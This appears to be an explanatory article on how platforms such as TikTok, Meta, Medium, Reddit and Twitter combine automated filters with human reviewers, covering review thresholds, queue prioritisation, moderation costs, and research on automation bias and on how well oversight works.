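# Human Review, Automated Curation and Editorial Control on Platforms for User-Generated Content

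## How do platforms combine automated filters and human reviewers?

User-generated content is the posts, videos, comments and other material that people make and upload to a platform without being commissioned by the company that runs it. It fills social networks such as Facebook, video services such as TikTok and YouTube, discussion sites such as Reddit and writing platforms such as Medium. Whoever makes and uploads an item is its creator, whether or not the item earns money. Platforms generally let almost anyone publish and then decide how widely to show each item, whereas a newspaper editor picks a few articles and the public never sees the rest.

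Curation means every decision about what a platform shows, to whom and how prominently. Moderation is the part of curation that enforces rules against items or accounts. Regulators and lawmakers use the term for more than deletion, which is often all people mean by it. In *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), the UK communications regulator Ofcom includes all efforts to prevent, remove or reduce the visibility of certain content. The definition in the EU's Digital Services Act also covers steps that affect how visible and accessible an item is, as the legal scholar Emmanuel Vargas Penagos explains in *Platforms on the hook* (2025). Editorial control is the underlying power to select, order and present material. A company can exercise it through written rules, software or one employee's choice.

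Removal and recommendation belong to one chain of choices because both determine who sees an item. Ofcom describes an extreme case in which a service leaves an item online but drops it from every feed and list, so that only people with the link or a very specific search will find it. For the creator, that comes close to removal. Some items have features that would normally lead a service to promote them and others that would lead it to demote them. At least one company told Ofcom that it finds such items hard to handle and may assign several expert teams to them. The Oversight Board, the independent body that examines Meta's decisions on Facebook and Instagram, observed in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that machines now make most moderation decisions. It treated rule enforcement and recommendation together, as two ways automation determines what people see.

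Platforms receive too many uploads for people to review each one. They therefore run every upload through automated filters, meaning software that scores or matches an item and triggers an action, and reserve human review, a person's judgement of an individual item, for a selection of them. TikTok receives more than 100 million new videos a day, according to News Trends' *How AI helps TikTok moderate more than 100 million daily uploads*, and employs more than 40,000 safety professionals, according to TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation*. If all of them only watched new videos, each would face about 2,500 a day. Meta counted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

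### One video from upload to audience

Suppose a museum guide uploads a one-minute clip about an antique rifle to a video-sharing service. TikTok and Ofcom have both described what happens next, though Ofcom stresses that its version is simplified and may not match any company exactly.

Software compares the clip with databases of material that the platform or its partners have already found to break the rules. It uses hashes, digital fingerprints that let a service recognise a copy without holding the original. Companies share some of these databases through bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and they matter most for images of child sexual abuse. A match blocks the upload before publication. No person reviews the new upload, because the company already made the judgement when it added the original to the database. If an item is missing from the database,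 the software misses every copy of it. The Oversight Board found one such gap at Meta, which had not added an explicit AI-generated image resembling an Indian public figure to its database until the Board asked about it. Meta had added a similar image of an American public figure because of press reports, but the Indian image had received no press coverage.

The rifle clip matches nothing, so it goes on to a classifier, which is software trained on examples that people labelled to estimate how likely an item is to break a given rule. TikTok's systems process keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. If they detect no violation, the video goes live without human review. If they detect one with high confidence, which TikTok associates with clear-cut areas such as nudity, they remove the video. Doubtful cases go to a safety team. After a removal, the creator receives the reason and a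 way to appeal. In the EU, the platform must send a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation.

In the US and Canada, a member of TikTok's safety team confirmed each violation before a video was removed, until TikTok (2021) announced that software would begin removing some kinds of video at upload. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta has begun testing enforcement tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as part of a wider shift from human to AI review.

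Creators are greatly affected by whether software removes a post on its own or sends it to a human reviewer. The Oversight Board examined an Instagram post from Brazil that used photographs, some with visible nipples, to teach the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's nudity classifier had removed the post, even though Meta's rules allowed such images for health education and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the picture. Meta then improved its detection of text and other contextual signals. Over 30 days in early 2023, this change sent an extra 2,500 items to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically, a tiny number for a network of Instagram's size.

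If the classifier gives the rifle clip a middling score, the clip joins a queue that software puts in order. Meta ranks items by the severity of the possible harm, how fast people are sharing them and the likelihood of a violation. Software also routes each item to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Services differ in how they treat the clip while it waits. Ofcom found that suspect items may stay online, sometimes with less prominence, until a person confirms a violation. The creator may not know that a review is under way.

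Reviewers may be employees or work for a subcontractor. TikTok gives its moderators software that picks out objects such as weapons in individual frames, and the moderator then judges the context, such as a museum lesson. Hard cases go to senior colleagues. Reviewers sometimes disagree. Vargas Penagos describes a 2023 Facebook video in which a Pakistani politician called in parliament for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's systems flagged it 45 times. One reviewer found a violation and another found none. Policy experts then concluded that the video broke no rule, and the Oversight Board upheld their decision. Meta also uses its reviewers' decisions to train its software.

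TikTok bars videos that it considers unsuitable for a general audience over 13 from For You, its feed of recommended videos, even if they break no rule. The videos stay on the creator's profile, but strangers are much less likely to come across them. TikTok (2024) extended this penalty to whole accounts. If a creator repeatedly posts material that falls short of the feed's standards, TikTok can temporarily make the entire account ineligible for the feed and harder to find in search. It notifies the creator, who can appeal.

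Checks continue after publication. If the clip gets a high number of views, TikTok's software may send it to a moderator for another look. Viewers can report it, usually by choosing the rule they think it breaks, and more than 400 outside organisations can report it through a dedicated channel. Not every report reaches a person. At Meta, for example, software handles a report on its own when it can analyse the item. If TikTok removes the clip and the guide appeals, a moderator decides whether to restore it.

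Companies like to point out how much of their moderation happens before anyone complains. In its *Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2025, TikTok writes that it takes the vast majority of its action proactively. Ofcom cites YouTube's figure that automated flagging was the first to detect 93.7% of the videos YouTube removed in early 2023. Such percentages describe only removals and don't measure how many violations were missed or how many removals were mistakes.

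### The range of possible actions

Removal is the bluntest of several tools. Ofcom's overview and TikTok's own descriptions yield roughly the following list.

| Action | What changes for the audience | What the creator may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Nobody can open the item | A notice, often with a penalty on the account |
| Age-restrict | Only adults can view it | Younger viewers disappear |
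| Blur or cover | Viewers must click through a warning screen | The screen, and sometimes a notification |
| Label | Viewers see added context, such as a note that others dispute a claim | The label |
| Limit sharing | People cannot forward the item freely | Slower spread |
| Demote or exclude from feeds | The item stays online but fewer people come across it | Fewer views, sometimes with no explanation |
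| Promote | More people come across it | More views |

Companies often combine these measures. TikTok told legislators in Jersey that it may keep up a documentary, educational or satirical video that would otherwise break its rules if the video is in the public interest, and then add a label or warning screen or exclude it from the feed. The rifle clip could easily be treated this way. A service can also demote an item for some viewers and not others. Demotion is the hardest action for creators to detect. In 2023 Ofcom noted that some companies had started to publish their policies on demotion, but in less detail than their rules on removal.

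### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The phrase "human oversight" is vague about how involved people are in a platform's decisions. Vargas Penagos distinguishes three degrees of involvement, using terms from an expert group that advised the EU on artificial intelligence in 2019.

With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. On TikTok, for example, software flags doubtful videos and a moderator decides on them. On Lego Life, a children's app, staff check each post before other users can see it.

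With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while people design it, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Meta describes such an arrangement in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Before release, staff test each model against the decisions of the company's most experienced reviewers. Afterwards they track its accuracy and adjust it if its performance shifts. No employee has to see a given post before the model acts on it.

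A human in command decides whether and when to use an automated system, considering its legal, social and economic effects, and can override it. Meta's managers have this role when they choose which areas of enforcement to give to AI and which decisions to leave to people, such as the final appeal against losing an account. Several companies made a similar choice early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had fewer reviewers at work and let software remove more content on its own. Wrongful removals and appeals increased, according to a European Commission assessment that Vargas Penagos summarises.

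A platform can use all of these at once for different kinds of items. The labels describe a person's formal position, not what the person does in it. Someone who approves whatever the machine proposes is still technically in the loop. Lawyers call this practice rubber-stamping or "quasi-automation".

On Reddit, unpaid moderators run individual communities with Automoderator, a fairly simple tool that flags posts according to set rules. Researchers cited by Vargas Penagos found that Automoderator made moderation more efficient, but that volunteers also had to correct its mistakes and answer more complaints.

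### People who choose what to promote

Besides rejecting posts, human reviewers also choose which ones to promote. Medium, a platform for essays and articles, has relied on this more openly than most and has changed its method several times. In 2017 its curation team went through about 25,000 posts a day to find a handful for the homepage and emails, a former manager of the team recalled in Pirate Wires' *What happened to Medium*. Medium later moved towards distribution by algorithm, then brought back human selection with a programme called Boost, according to *What is Medium's Boost program actually* (2024).

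Under Medium's Boost process, selected publication editors, known as community nominators, could each nominate a few stories a week. Medium's curators checked the nominations against the company's distribution guidelines, and those that passed went to a wider audience. Online Writing Club's *13 Medium publications that can nominate* included an explanation of the process by Ariel Meadow Stallings of Medium and counted 62 nominators among about 8,000 active publications. Medium's curators assign every story they review to one of three quality levels.

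Medium has since ended the nominations. Caroll (2026), who was among the first editors to join, in March 2023, reported in *Medium Boost is dead, Medium isn't* that Medium's chief executive had announced the closure by email. She called the end of human curation there inevitable, but that seems to go too far. In *Medium Boost Nomination Program into Editor Partner Program 2026?*, a publication editor who writes as thebinjiang noted that nominations would stop on May 31, 2026, but that Medium's staff would keep looking for stories to boost. Writers lost the ability to put a story in front of a nominator. On June 1, a trial of an Editor Partner Program began with a small group of publications. Writers keep their full earnings, and the editor of a story receives a bonus worth 25% of them, the same editor explained in *Some Thoughts About The Latest Medium Partner Program update* (2026). These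 accounts come from people who write and edit on Medium, and details may have changed since the trial started.

Choosing good work to promote also helps platforms filter out other work. In Paragraph's interview *Inside Medium's mission to elevate authentic voices*, Medium's chief executive, Tony Stubblebine, credited the platform's curators and publication editors with keeping large amounts of AI-generated writing away from readers. He argued that the recommendation software filters such writing well because it has so much human curation to draw on. Stubblebine was describing his own product, but his account shows how a person's choice to promote one story can affect how the software treats thousands of others.

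### Checking before or after publication

A platform can check an item before or after publishing it. In pre-moderation, the item is held until a person or an automated system clears it. Books in seventeenth-century England needed a similar clearance, and John Milton complained that the licensing officials would have to be learned people willing to do a tedious job. Few platforms today have people check everything in advance. Besides Lego Life, Ofcom found this practice at the adult site Pornhub, while some services do it only for items they plan to feature. When checking happens after publication, the item goes live and the platform acts later if a classifier flags it or a viewer or moderator raises a concern.

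A filter that scores a video within seconds has much the same effect on viewers whether it runs just before or just after the video goes live, as long as any removal is immediate. A video that goes live and then waits for a human reviewer may stay online for minutes or hours. "Unvetted" can mean either that no person has reviewed the material or that neither a person nor a filter has. A TikTok video that has passed only the automated upload check is unvetted in the first sense.

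However a company combines filters and human reviewers, it makes choices for people who had little say in them. Should viewers be able to see material that nobody has checked, and who may decide that for them? Creators accept the terms when they sign up, but it is doubtful how much they have agreed to. Reviewers look at the worst uploads so that others don't have to, and may be owed something for it. When a filter, a tired reviewer and a company policy all contribute to a wrong decision, it is not obvious who should answer for it.

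## How is it decided which posts a person looks at?

Whether a person looks at a post usually depends on the score a classifier gives it. The company sets score thresholds above which software removes a post or sends it to a reviewer. Lowering a threshold catches more harmful posts but also affects more innocent creators. The engineers who choose the thresholds are deciding how to weigh the harm posts cause against the harm to those creators, even if they treat the thresholds as technical settings.

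### What a threshold weighs

A filter's precision is the share of the posts it flags that break the rules, and its recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that it flags. Suppose users upload 200 rule-breaking posts in a day, and the filter flags 100 posts, 60 of which break the rules. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 30%. Poor precision leads to wrongful removals or wasted reviewer time, and poor recall leads to missed violations. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the filter then flags only the highest-scoring posts.

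People don't all want the same balance between precision and recall in what they see. In *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), sixteen social media users tried a tool for building personal filters, and in interviews they welcomed being able to set that balance themselves. On most platforms, the company sets it for everyone.

A platform can choose between leaving a post online, removing it and sending it to a reviewer by comparing the expected loss from each option. Let p be the probability that the post breaks a rule, m the loss from a missed violation, w the loss from a wrongful removal and r the cost of a review. The expected loss is p × m if the post stays online and (1 − p) × w if it is removed. If the reviewer is always right, the expected loss from a review is r. A platform that wants the lowest expected loss picks the smallest of the three, so it asks a person only when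 r is less than both p × m and (1 − p) × w.

If m = 1, w = 4 and r = 0.1, the company regards a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed violation, and a missed violation as ten times as bad as the expense of a review. It leaves up posts below p = 0.10, removes those above p = 0.975, and has a person look at everything in between. If the rule concerns death threats and the company raises m to 100, review starts at p = 0.001. If m stays at 1 but r rises above 0.8, review is never worthwhile, and the company removes every post above p = 0.8.

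The idea of letting a machine leave some cases undecided is much older than social media. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, trace it to two papers by C. K. Chow, one from 1957 on machines that read printed characters and another from 1970.

The calculation does not help in choosing m and w. A missed threat harms its target, and a wrongful removal harms the creator. The company pays for reviews directly but is affected by these harms mostly through complaints, departing users and fines. It therefore has good figures for r and a motive to underestimate m and w. The harm from a mistake also varies within a single rule. Wrongly removing a holiday photo under a nudity policy does less damage than wrongly removing a post about the symptoms of breast cancer.

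The calculation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, human review is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.38 and 0.95. At p = 0.2, for example, there is an 8% chance that the post is innocent and the reviewer removes it anyway. With w = 4, the expected harm from that mistake alone is 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 expected from leaving the post online.

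### A million posts a day

Because rule-breaking posts are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can send reviewers mostly posts that break no rules. On a hypothetical platform that receives 1,000,000 posts a day, 0.3%, or 3,000, break the rules. A filter that catches 90% of these and mistakenly flags 2% of the rest produces 2,700 correct flags and 19,940 false ones, so about 12% of its flags are correct. Checking all 22,640 flagged posts at one minute each takes about 377 hours, or about 47 people working eight-hour shifts.

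If each reviewer makes the wrong call on 10% of the posts that break a rule and 10% of those that don't, the outcome depends heavily on how many people review each flagged post.

| Who decides on the 22,640 flags | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Share of removals that are wrong | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter alone | 2,700 | 19,940 | 88% | 0 |
| One reviewer | 2,430 | 1,994 | 45% | 377 |
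| Two reviewers who must agree | 2,187 | 199 | 8% | 755 |
| The majority of three reviewers | 2,624 | 558 | 18% | 1,132 |

With a single reviewer, almost half of the creators whose posts are removed have done nothing wrong. Requiring two reviewers to agree cuts wrongful removals by 90% but lets another 243 violations through. The platform can save time by showing the second reviewer only the posts the first would remove, which brings total review time down to about 451 hours.

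These figures are calculated as if reviewers err independently, which is optimistic. Reviewers at one company work from the same guidelines, and several of them are likely to misjudge the same ambiguous post. If they also lean towards the machine's decision, their mistakes will coincide even more often. Requiring agreement also means that disputed posts stay online. Under this rule, the Pakistani politician's speech that Vargas Penagos describes would have stayed up, because the two Meta reviewers disagreed about it.

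The share of a filter's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that put hate speech at under 2% of posts on Twitter, now X, and violations of a broad set of norms at around 6% of comments on Reddit. If 6% of posts on the imaginary platform broke the rules, 74% of the same filter's flags would be correct. A company that tests a filter on a collection with many violations can therefore overestimate how well it will perform in use. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.7% of the million posts correctly.

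### When there are more posts than reviewers

The calculation above treats r as a fixed price, as if a company could always buy another minute of review. But the company has a limited number of reviewers on any given day, so reviewing one post makes others wait. The calculation should also count the harm that those posts do while they wait.

Computer scientists call the problem of deciding which cases software should hand to a person "learning to defer". Lykouris and Weng write that companies commonly use two fixed thresholds and send posts that fall between them to reviewers, much as in the calculation above. But fixed thresholds don't adjust to the length of the queue. On a busy day, more posts fall between them than reviewers can handle, and a backlog builds. On a quiet day, the software makes mistakes on posts just outside the range that reviewers would have had time to check.

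An average score can also hide how much similar posts differ. Suppose one kind of post is almost always a borderline insult, while another is usually a harmless joke but occasionally a real threat. The first kind has the higher average score, but a reviewer may do more good by checking the second, because reading those posts is more likely to change the decision.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the review queue into account. For each kind of post, the software estimates how much harm its best guess would do over the time people keep viewing the post. It sends the post to a reviewer only if that harm, multiplied by a weight, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. In a simulation where the number of reviewers switched between nine and two, this rule came close to an idealised benchmark, and methods that ignored the queue did much worse.

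Reviewers' decisions also train the filter, so the software learns little about posts that it never sends to them. In another of the simulations, 95% of posts of one kind were harmful, but posts of a different kind always had the longer queue and took up all the reviewers' time. Reviewers never saw the harmful kind, so the software never learned to remove it. The researchers solved this by giving priority to one post at a time that the software could learn from. A real platform could have the same problem in a language for which it employs few reviewers. Like the simple calculation, this work assumes that reviewers are always right.

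Which posts a person looks at depends on the order of the queue as well as on which posts enter it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways platforms rank posts. A platform can put the posts most likely to break a rule first. It can also multiply that likelihood by the post's recent views, which favours posts that are spreading now, or by the number of views it expects the post to get in future. Two of the paper's four authors work at Meta.

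All of these methods have difficulty because nobody knows in advance which posts will go viral. In the paper's example, a reviewer can check one post per period, and each period brings a new text post and a new video. The text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods, or 10 in all. The video does 3 units in its first period. After that, it is equally likely to stop spreading or to go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods. Ranking by current or expected harm always puts the new video first, so the reviewer never reaches the text posts, which do 10 units of harm per period. If the reviewer instead waits one period before checking each video, half of the videos stop spreading and need no review. The reviewer can then check the ones that go viral and spend the remaining time on text posts, which lowers the average harm to 8 units per period.

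Gocmen and colleagues rank posts for review by adding recent views to predicted future views and multiplying the sum by the likelihood of a violation. They cap the prediction so that a post with a small chance of breaking a rule does not move ahead in the queue just because it might become very popular. In simulations using real view counts from YouTube videos, their method cut views of rule-breaking material by at least 3.6% compared with existing practice. It could also match existing practice with 11% to 20% less reviewer time. Because the team generated the violation probabilities artificially, the savings on a live platform could differ.

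Counting views is a debatable way to measure harm. A threat to one person may do its harm in a single view, but a ranking based on reach would place it behind a mildly offensive video with a million viewers. A platform can correct for this by also ranking posts by severity, as Meta does. Who created a post can matter too, for example when a company gives prominent accounts an extra layer of review.

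Reddit's volunteer moderators can work through their queue in any order they like. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) found very different habits among the moderators it questioned. One put reports from people ahead of reports from software. Several started with posts that a filter had held back, so they could quickly restore any it had wrongly removed. Some took posts before comments because more people see posts, while others started with comments because personal attacks are more likely there. Many stressed that the order mattered less than getting through the whole queue. Reviewers at the largest platforms can't look at everything, because software selects only a small share of posts for them to see.

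### Deciding in advance where to trust the filter

A company can also decide in advance which kinds of post to leave to software, as TikTok does with clear cases of nudity. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested whether people with no special training could make this decision. In conditional delegation, people look at a filter's output before the filter goes live and identify the kinds of post on which it is reliable. The platform then acts on the filter's output only for those kinds of post. It can send the rest to a reviewer or a different filter, or leave them alone.

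The researchers recruited 240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Most searched a collection of comments, saw how a filter had labelled each one, and chose at least ten keywords. The system reported a comment only if it contained one of these keywords and the filter also labelled it toxic. A comparison group wrote plain keyword rules, like those of Reddit's Automoderator, that reported every comment containing a keyword. Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments from the same source as the filter's training data, and the other half with Reddit comments, which were unlike the training data.

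On both collections, the filter was more precise with the participants' keywords than without them. On Wikipedia comments, the combination also beat the plain keyword rules. One of the best keywords there was "you". A rule that reported every comment containing that word would have been useless, but the filter was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of it.

The results were less encouraging on Reddit comments, which were unfamiliar to the filter. Even at a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Conditional delegation improved on that but did no better than plain keyword rules. Some participants also saw a list of the words that had most influenced the filter. They often used words from it as keywords, including a common swear word that many Reddit users write without hostility. On Reddit, their keywords as a set were less precise than the plain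 rules.

Lai and colleagues paid a bonus for each batch of correct reports and deducted the same amount for each batch of wrong ones, in effect setting m equal to w. Someone who cares more about wrongful removals might prefer different keywords. The experiment also ignored comments that didn't match the chosen keywords, so it provides little information about missed violations. In a separate trial, they ran a version of their filter on a Reddit community, where it reported comments to the moderators. The moderators asked them to shut it down because too many of the reports were wrong.

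### One day on Twitter

Outsiders can rarely check what a large platform does with rule-breaking posts. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did so for Twitter in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using a copy of every public tweet from the 24 hours beginning on September 21, 2022. They drew 540,000 tweets from it, covering eight languages and, as a check, four countries where English was the main language on Twitter. Three trained native speakers judged whether each tweet was hateful under Twitter's policy at the time, meaning that it attacked people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender. On average across languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

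Five months later, the researchers looked up every tweet again. About 80% of the hateful ones were still online. The data do not show whether Twitter or the user deleted a tweet, so Twitter may have removed only some of the other 20.4%. Account suspensions, which only the company can impose, accounted for 8.6%. After the researchers allowed for other differences between tweets, hateful ones were barely more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear, and adult content 17 points. Explicitly violent hate was about as likely to disappear as other hate, although the sample contained too few such tweets to detect small differences. Hateful tweets that drew a lot of early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear.

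Users posted these tweets about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, but the five-month window for removals ran well into his ownership. The researchers think most enforcement would have happened in roughly the first month, while the earlier team was still in place, so they attribute the results mainly to that team. Leaving out accounts that the new management reinstated did not change the findings. The audit therefore can't show how X moderates today.

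Tonneau and colleagues also ran filters on the same tweets to see whether software could have done the job alone. Of the several scoring models they compared, Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that scores toxic comments, did best in all eight languages. No threshold gave it both good precision and good recall. It often flagged tweets that were rude without attacking a group, or that quoted hateful language instead of expressing it. GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, found much of the hate but with very low precision. Stronger models have come out since, so this result may be dated. The human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, which limits how well any filter can score against their labels.

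The filters were far better at ranking. Half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. At that rate, reviewers on the imaginary platform above would read 32,000 posts a day to find 1,500 violations. In the worked example, they read only 22,640 flags to find 2,700, so the example assumed a better filter than these.

The researchers then simulated a system in which people review tweets in order of priority. They ranked each tweet by its hatefulness score multiplied by the logarithm of its early engagement, meaning likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The logarithm stopped a few viral tweets from crowding out everything else. Three reviewers checked each tweet, and each reviewer read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, which works out to about 267 fully reviewed tweets a day per moderator. The researchers took the number of moderators from figures that X reported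 to the EU in 2023 and assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech.

With that staffing, review would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets, on average across the six languages for which X reported numbers. Exposure would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators would be enough to prevent most exposure in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a comparable result.

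Some of the simulation's assumptions make review look less effective than it might be. Three reviewers per tweet is probably more than platforms use, and Twitter is likely to have had more moderators in 2022 than X reported after its staff cuts. Other assumptions make review look more effective. The simulation assumes that reviewers act before more people see a hateful tweet and always recognise it as hateful. It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure the exposure prevented. Software on a live platform would have to predict which tweets will spread, the problem that Gocmen and colleagues set out to solve.

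The researchers also estimated the annual cost of doing much better. They assumed a wage of $20 an hour for English and adjusted it for local purchasing power in other languages, down to $4.53 for Arabic. The percentages in the table are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hateful tweets | About $66 million (1.3%) | $21 million (0.4%) | About $400 million (7.9%) |
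| Have people review 80% of hateful tweets | About $420 million (8.2%) | $14 million (0.3%) | About $840 million (16.6%) |

Overall, preventing 80% of the exposure to hateful tweets would cost less than reviewing 80% of the tweets, because two thirds of them received no engagement in the first ten minutes and a platform trying to limit exposure can leave most of those alone. For German, however, reviewing would cost less. Arabic and Turkish raise the total cost for all eight languages because the filters work poorly for them. The estimates cover wages but not management, training or software.

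Tonneau and colleagues call stronger moderation financially feasible because it would cost less than the largest fines that regulators can impose. Moderating all English-language tweets worldwide would cost 1.3% of revenue, while the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. Covering all eight languages would cost 7.9%, which is below the British maximum but above the 6% that the EU's Digital Services Act allows. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in force when the tweets were posted, allowed fines of up to €50 million. The comparison shows that a company could afford the work, but whether it would gain by doing it also depends on how likely a regulator is to impose the maximum fine. Despite the German law, hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages.

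The cost also depends on how carefully people review. If each tweet had one reviewer, working at 200 tweets an hour, preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would cost 1.3% of revenue instead of 7.9%. But the simulation leaves out wrongful removals, and in the worked example, 45% of removals are wrong when a single reviewer errs 10% of the time.

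## What is the human reviewer for, and does review deliver it?

More careful review is worth its cost only if reviewers contribute something that software can't. Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person, though it is the one most people would name. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine purposes that a person can serve in an automated process. They complain that lawmakers who require a person rarely explain which purpose they have in mind, so nobody can tell whether the requirement works. Six of the nine bear directly on moderation.

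| Purpose | What the person does | Example on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Overrules the software when it is wrong | Restores a health post that a nudity filter removed |
| Acting when the system fails | Takes over or switches the software off | Stops a filter after a faulty update |
| Giving reasons | Explains a decision so that the creator can accept or contest it | Tells a comedian why a joke counted as a threat |
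| Respecting dignity | Treats the creator as a person and not as data | Listens to someone who is about to lose an account |
| Bearing responsibility | Answers for the decision | Signs off on closing a news outlet's page |
| Slowing the process | Puts a delay between the software's verdict and its effect | Checks a sample before software closes hundreds of accounts |

The other three purposes are preserving jobs, linking a system to its users, and standing in for something else, for instance as proof that a company has taken a required step. One reviewer can serve several purposes, and these can conflict. A reviewer whose job is to slow the software down makes the system less efficient by design.

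The legal scholars Griffin and Stallman (2024), in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement*, argued that several of these purposes don't fit moderation. Because the work is stressful and poorly paid, they called saving jobs a very bad reason for review and doubted that review does much for anyone's dignity. They saw less need for a person to bear responsibility, because EU law already regulates the company's liability. The remaining purposes were correcting errors and making decisions understandable to users. Their shorter list omitted emergencies and slowing the process, so their objection does not apply to those two.

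### Catching the machine's mistakes

Software can get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a toy gun for a real one. It can also apply a usually sound rule where the context makes it wrong, or make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. In principle, a reviewer can correct all of these errors.

Crootof and colleagues describe a case that gives a rough idea of how much reviewers achieve. Michigan used the MIDAS system to detect unemployment insurance fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody checked, and charged those who did not reply, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but reviewers seem to have stopped many false accusations and approved many other false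 ones.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Crootof and colleagues summarise the failures he catalogued. Some reviewers rubber-stamp the software's decisions. Others try to judge for themselves but give the machine's answer too much weight, which psychologists call automation bias. People who no longer make decisions unaided lose the skill to do so. When reviewers depart from the machine's advice, they may do it in a prejudiced way. It is also odd to ask people to check a system that is meant to perform better than they do.

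Green thought that requiring human oversight could even do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look more acceptable and lets the agency that bought it avoid blame. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. He was writing about government, but a regulator could ask a platform for the same evidence about its reviewers.

Experiments show that automation bias can be strong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On a monitoring task, people with the aid did worse than people without it, missing events that the aid failed to announce. They also followed its recommendations when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted them. A moderator makes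 this kind of mistake when they remove a post because the software marked a slur, even though the author is plainly quoting an abuser.

Warning people about the machine's limits does not seem to help much. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered that judges who use software to assess defendants be told about its limitations. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested this remedy, and Crootof and colleagues report that the warnings had limited effects.

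Agreeing with the software can also be a sensible way to save time. If a filter's flags are right 95% of the time, a reviewer who approves every flag without reading the posts will also be right 95% of the time. A company that scores reviewers on accuracy might therefore mistake that reviewer for one of its best. It could find out by slipping known software errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer corrects. Reviewers with demanding quotas have even more reason to approve quickly. Griffin and Stallman expect that giving them more decisions to check would produce more rubber-stamping and few better decisions.

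How the software presents its view also matters. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025), 893 people wrote notes adding context to political posts, as volunteers do for Community Notes on X. A language model then supported each note, restated it neutrally or argued against it, and the participants revised their notes. Another 1,354 people rated the notes before and after revision. Participants were less likely to engage with feedback that argued against them, but when they did engage, this kind was the most likely to improve the note. Those who engaged may have been more careful writers anyway. Still, the result suggests that a moderation tool could present the best case against its own verdict, so that the reviewer considers it before agreeing.

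### Flags on Wikipedia

A machine's influence on a human reviewer is not always harmful, because people have biases of their own. Wikipedia volunteers who check recent edits and undo damaging ones often rely on social signals, such as whether the editor has an account or a profile page. They therefore view editors without accounts with extra suspicion and can miss damage by established editors.

Nathan TeBlunthuis, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Halfaker examined whether software changes this in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2021). A Wikipedia tool shows volunteers these social signals and flags an edit if a model's estimate of how likely it is to be damaging passes a threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are much alike, except that only those above it are flagged, so the researchers could estimate the flag's effect by comparing how often volunteers undid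 each group. The study is a quasi-experiment, with the threshold taking the place of random assignment.

Volunteers undid edits more often when they were flagged, especially edits by established editors, whom they would otherwise have trusted. Editors without accounts gained in relative terms because the flags drew attention to damage by everyone else, so suspicion fell less heavily on newcomers. Other volunteers were also less likely to reverse the removal of a flagged edit, which may be because the removals were better or because those volunteers deferred to the flag.

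The researchers concluded that flags can make moderation fairer in some contexts, but warned that the relationship is complex. The study's design is most informative about edits near the threshold, where the model's predictions are uncertain. Wikipedia's volunteers can also see an edit's history and discuss it in public, which a contractor working through a queue usually can't do.

### Two reviewers and 45 flags

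Automation bias can't explain why the two reviewers of the Pakistani politician's speech disagreed, because one of them decided that the video broke no rule even though the software had flagged it 45 times.

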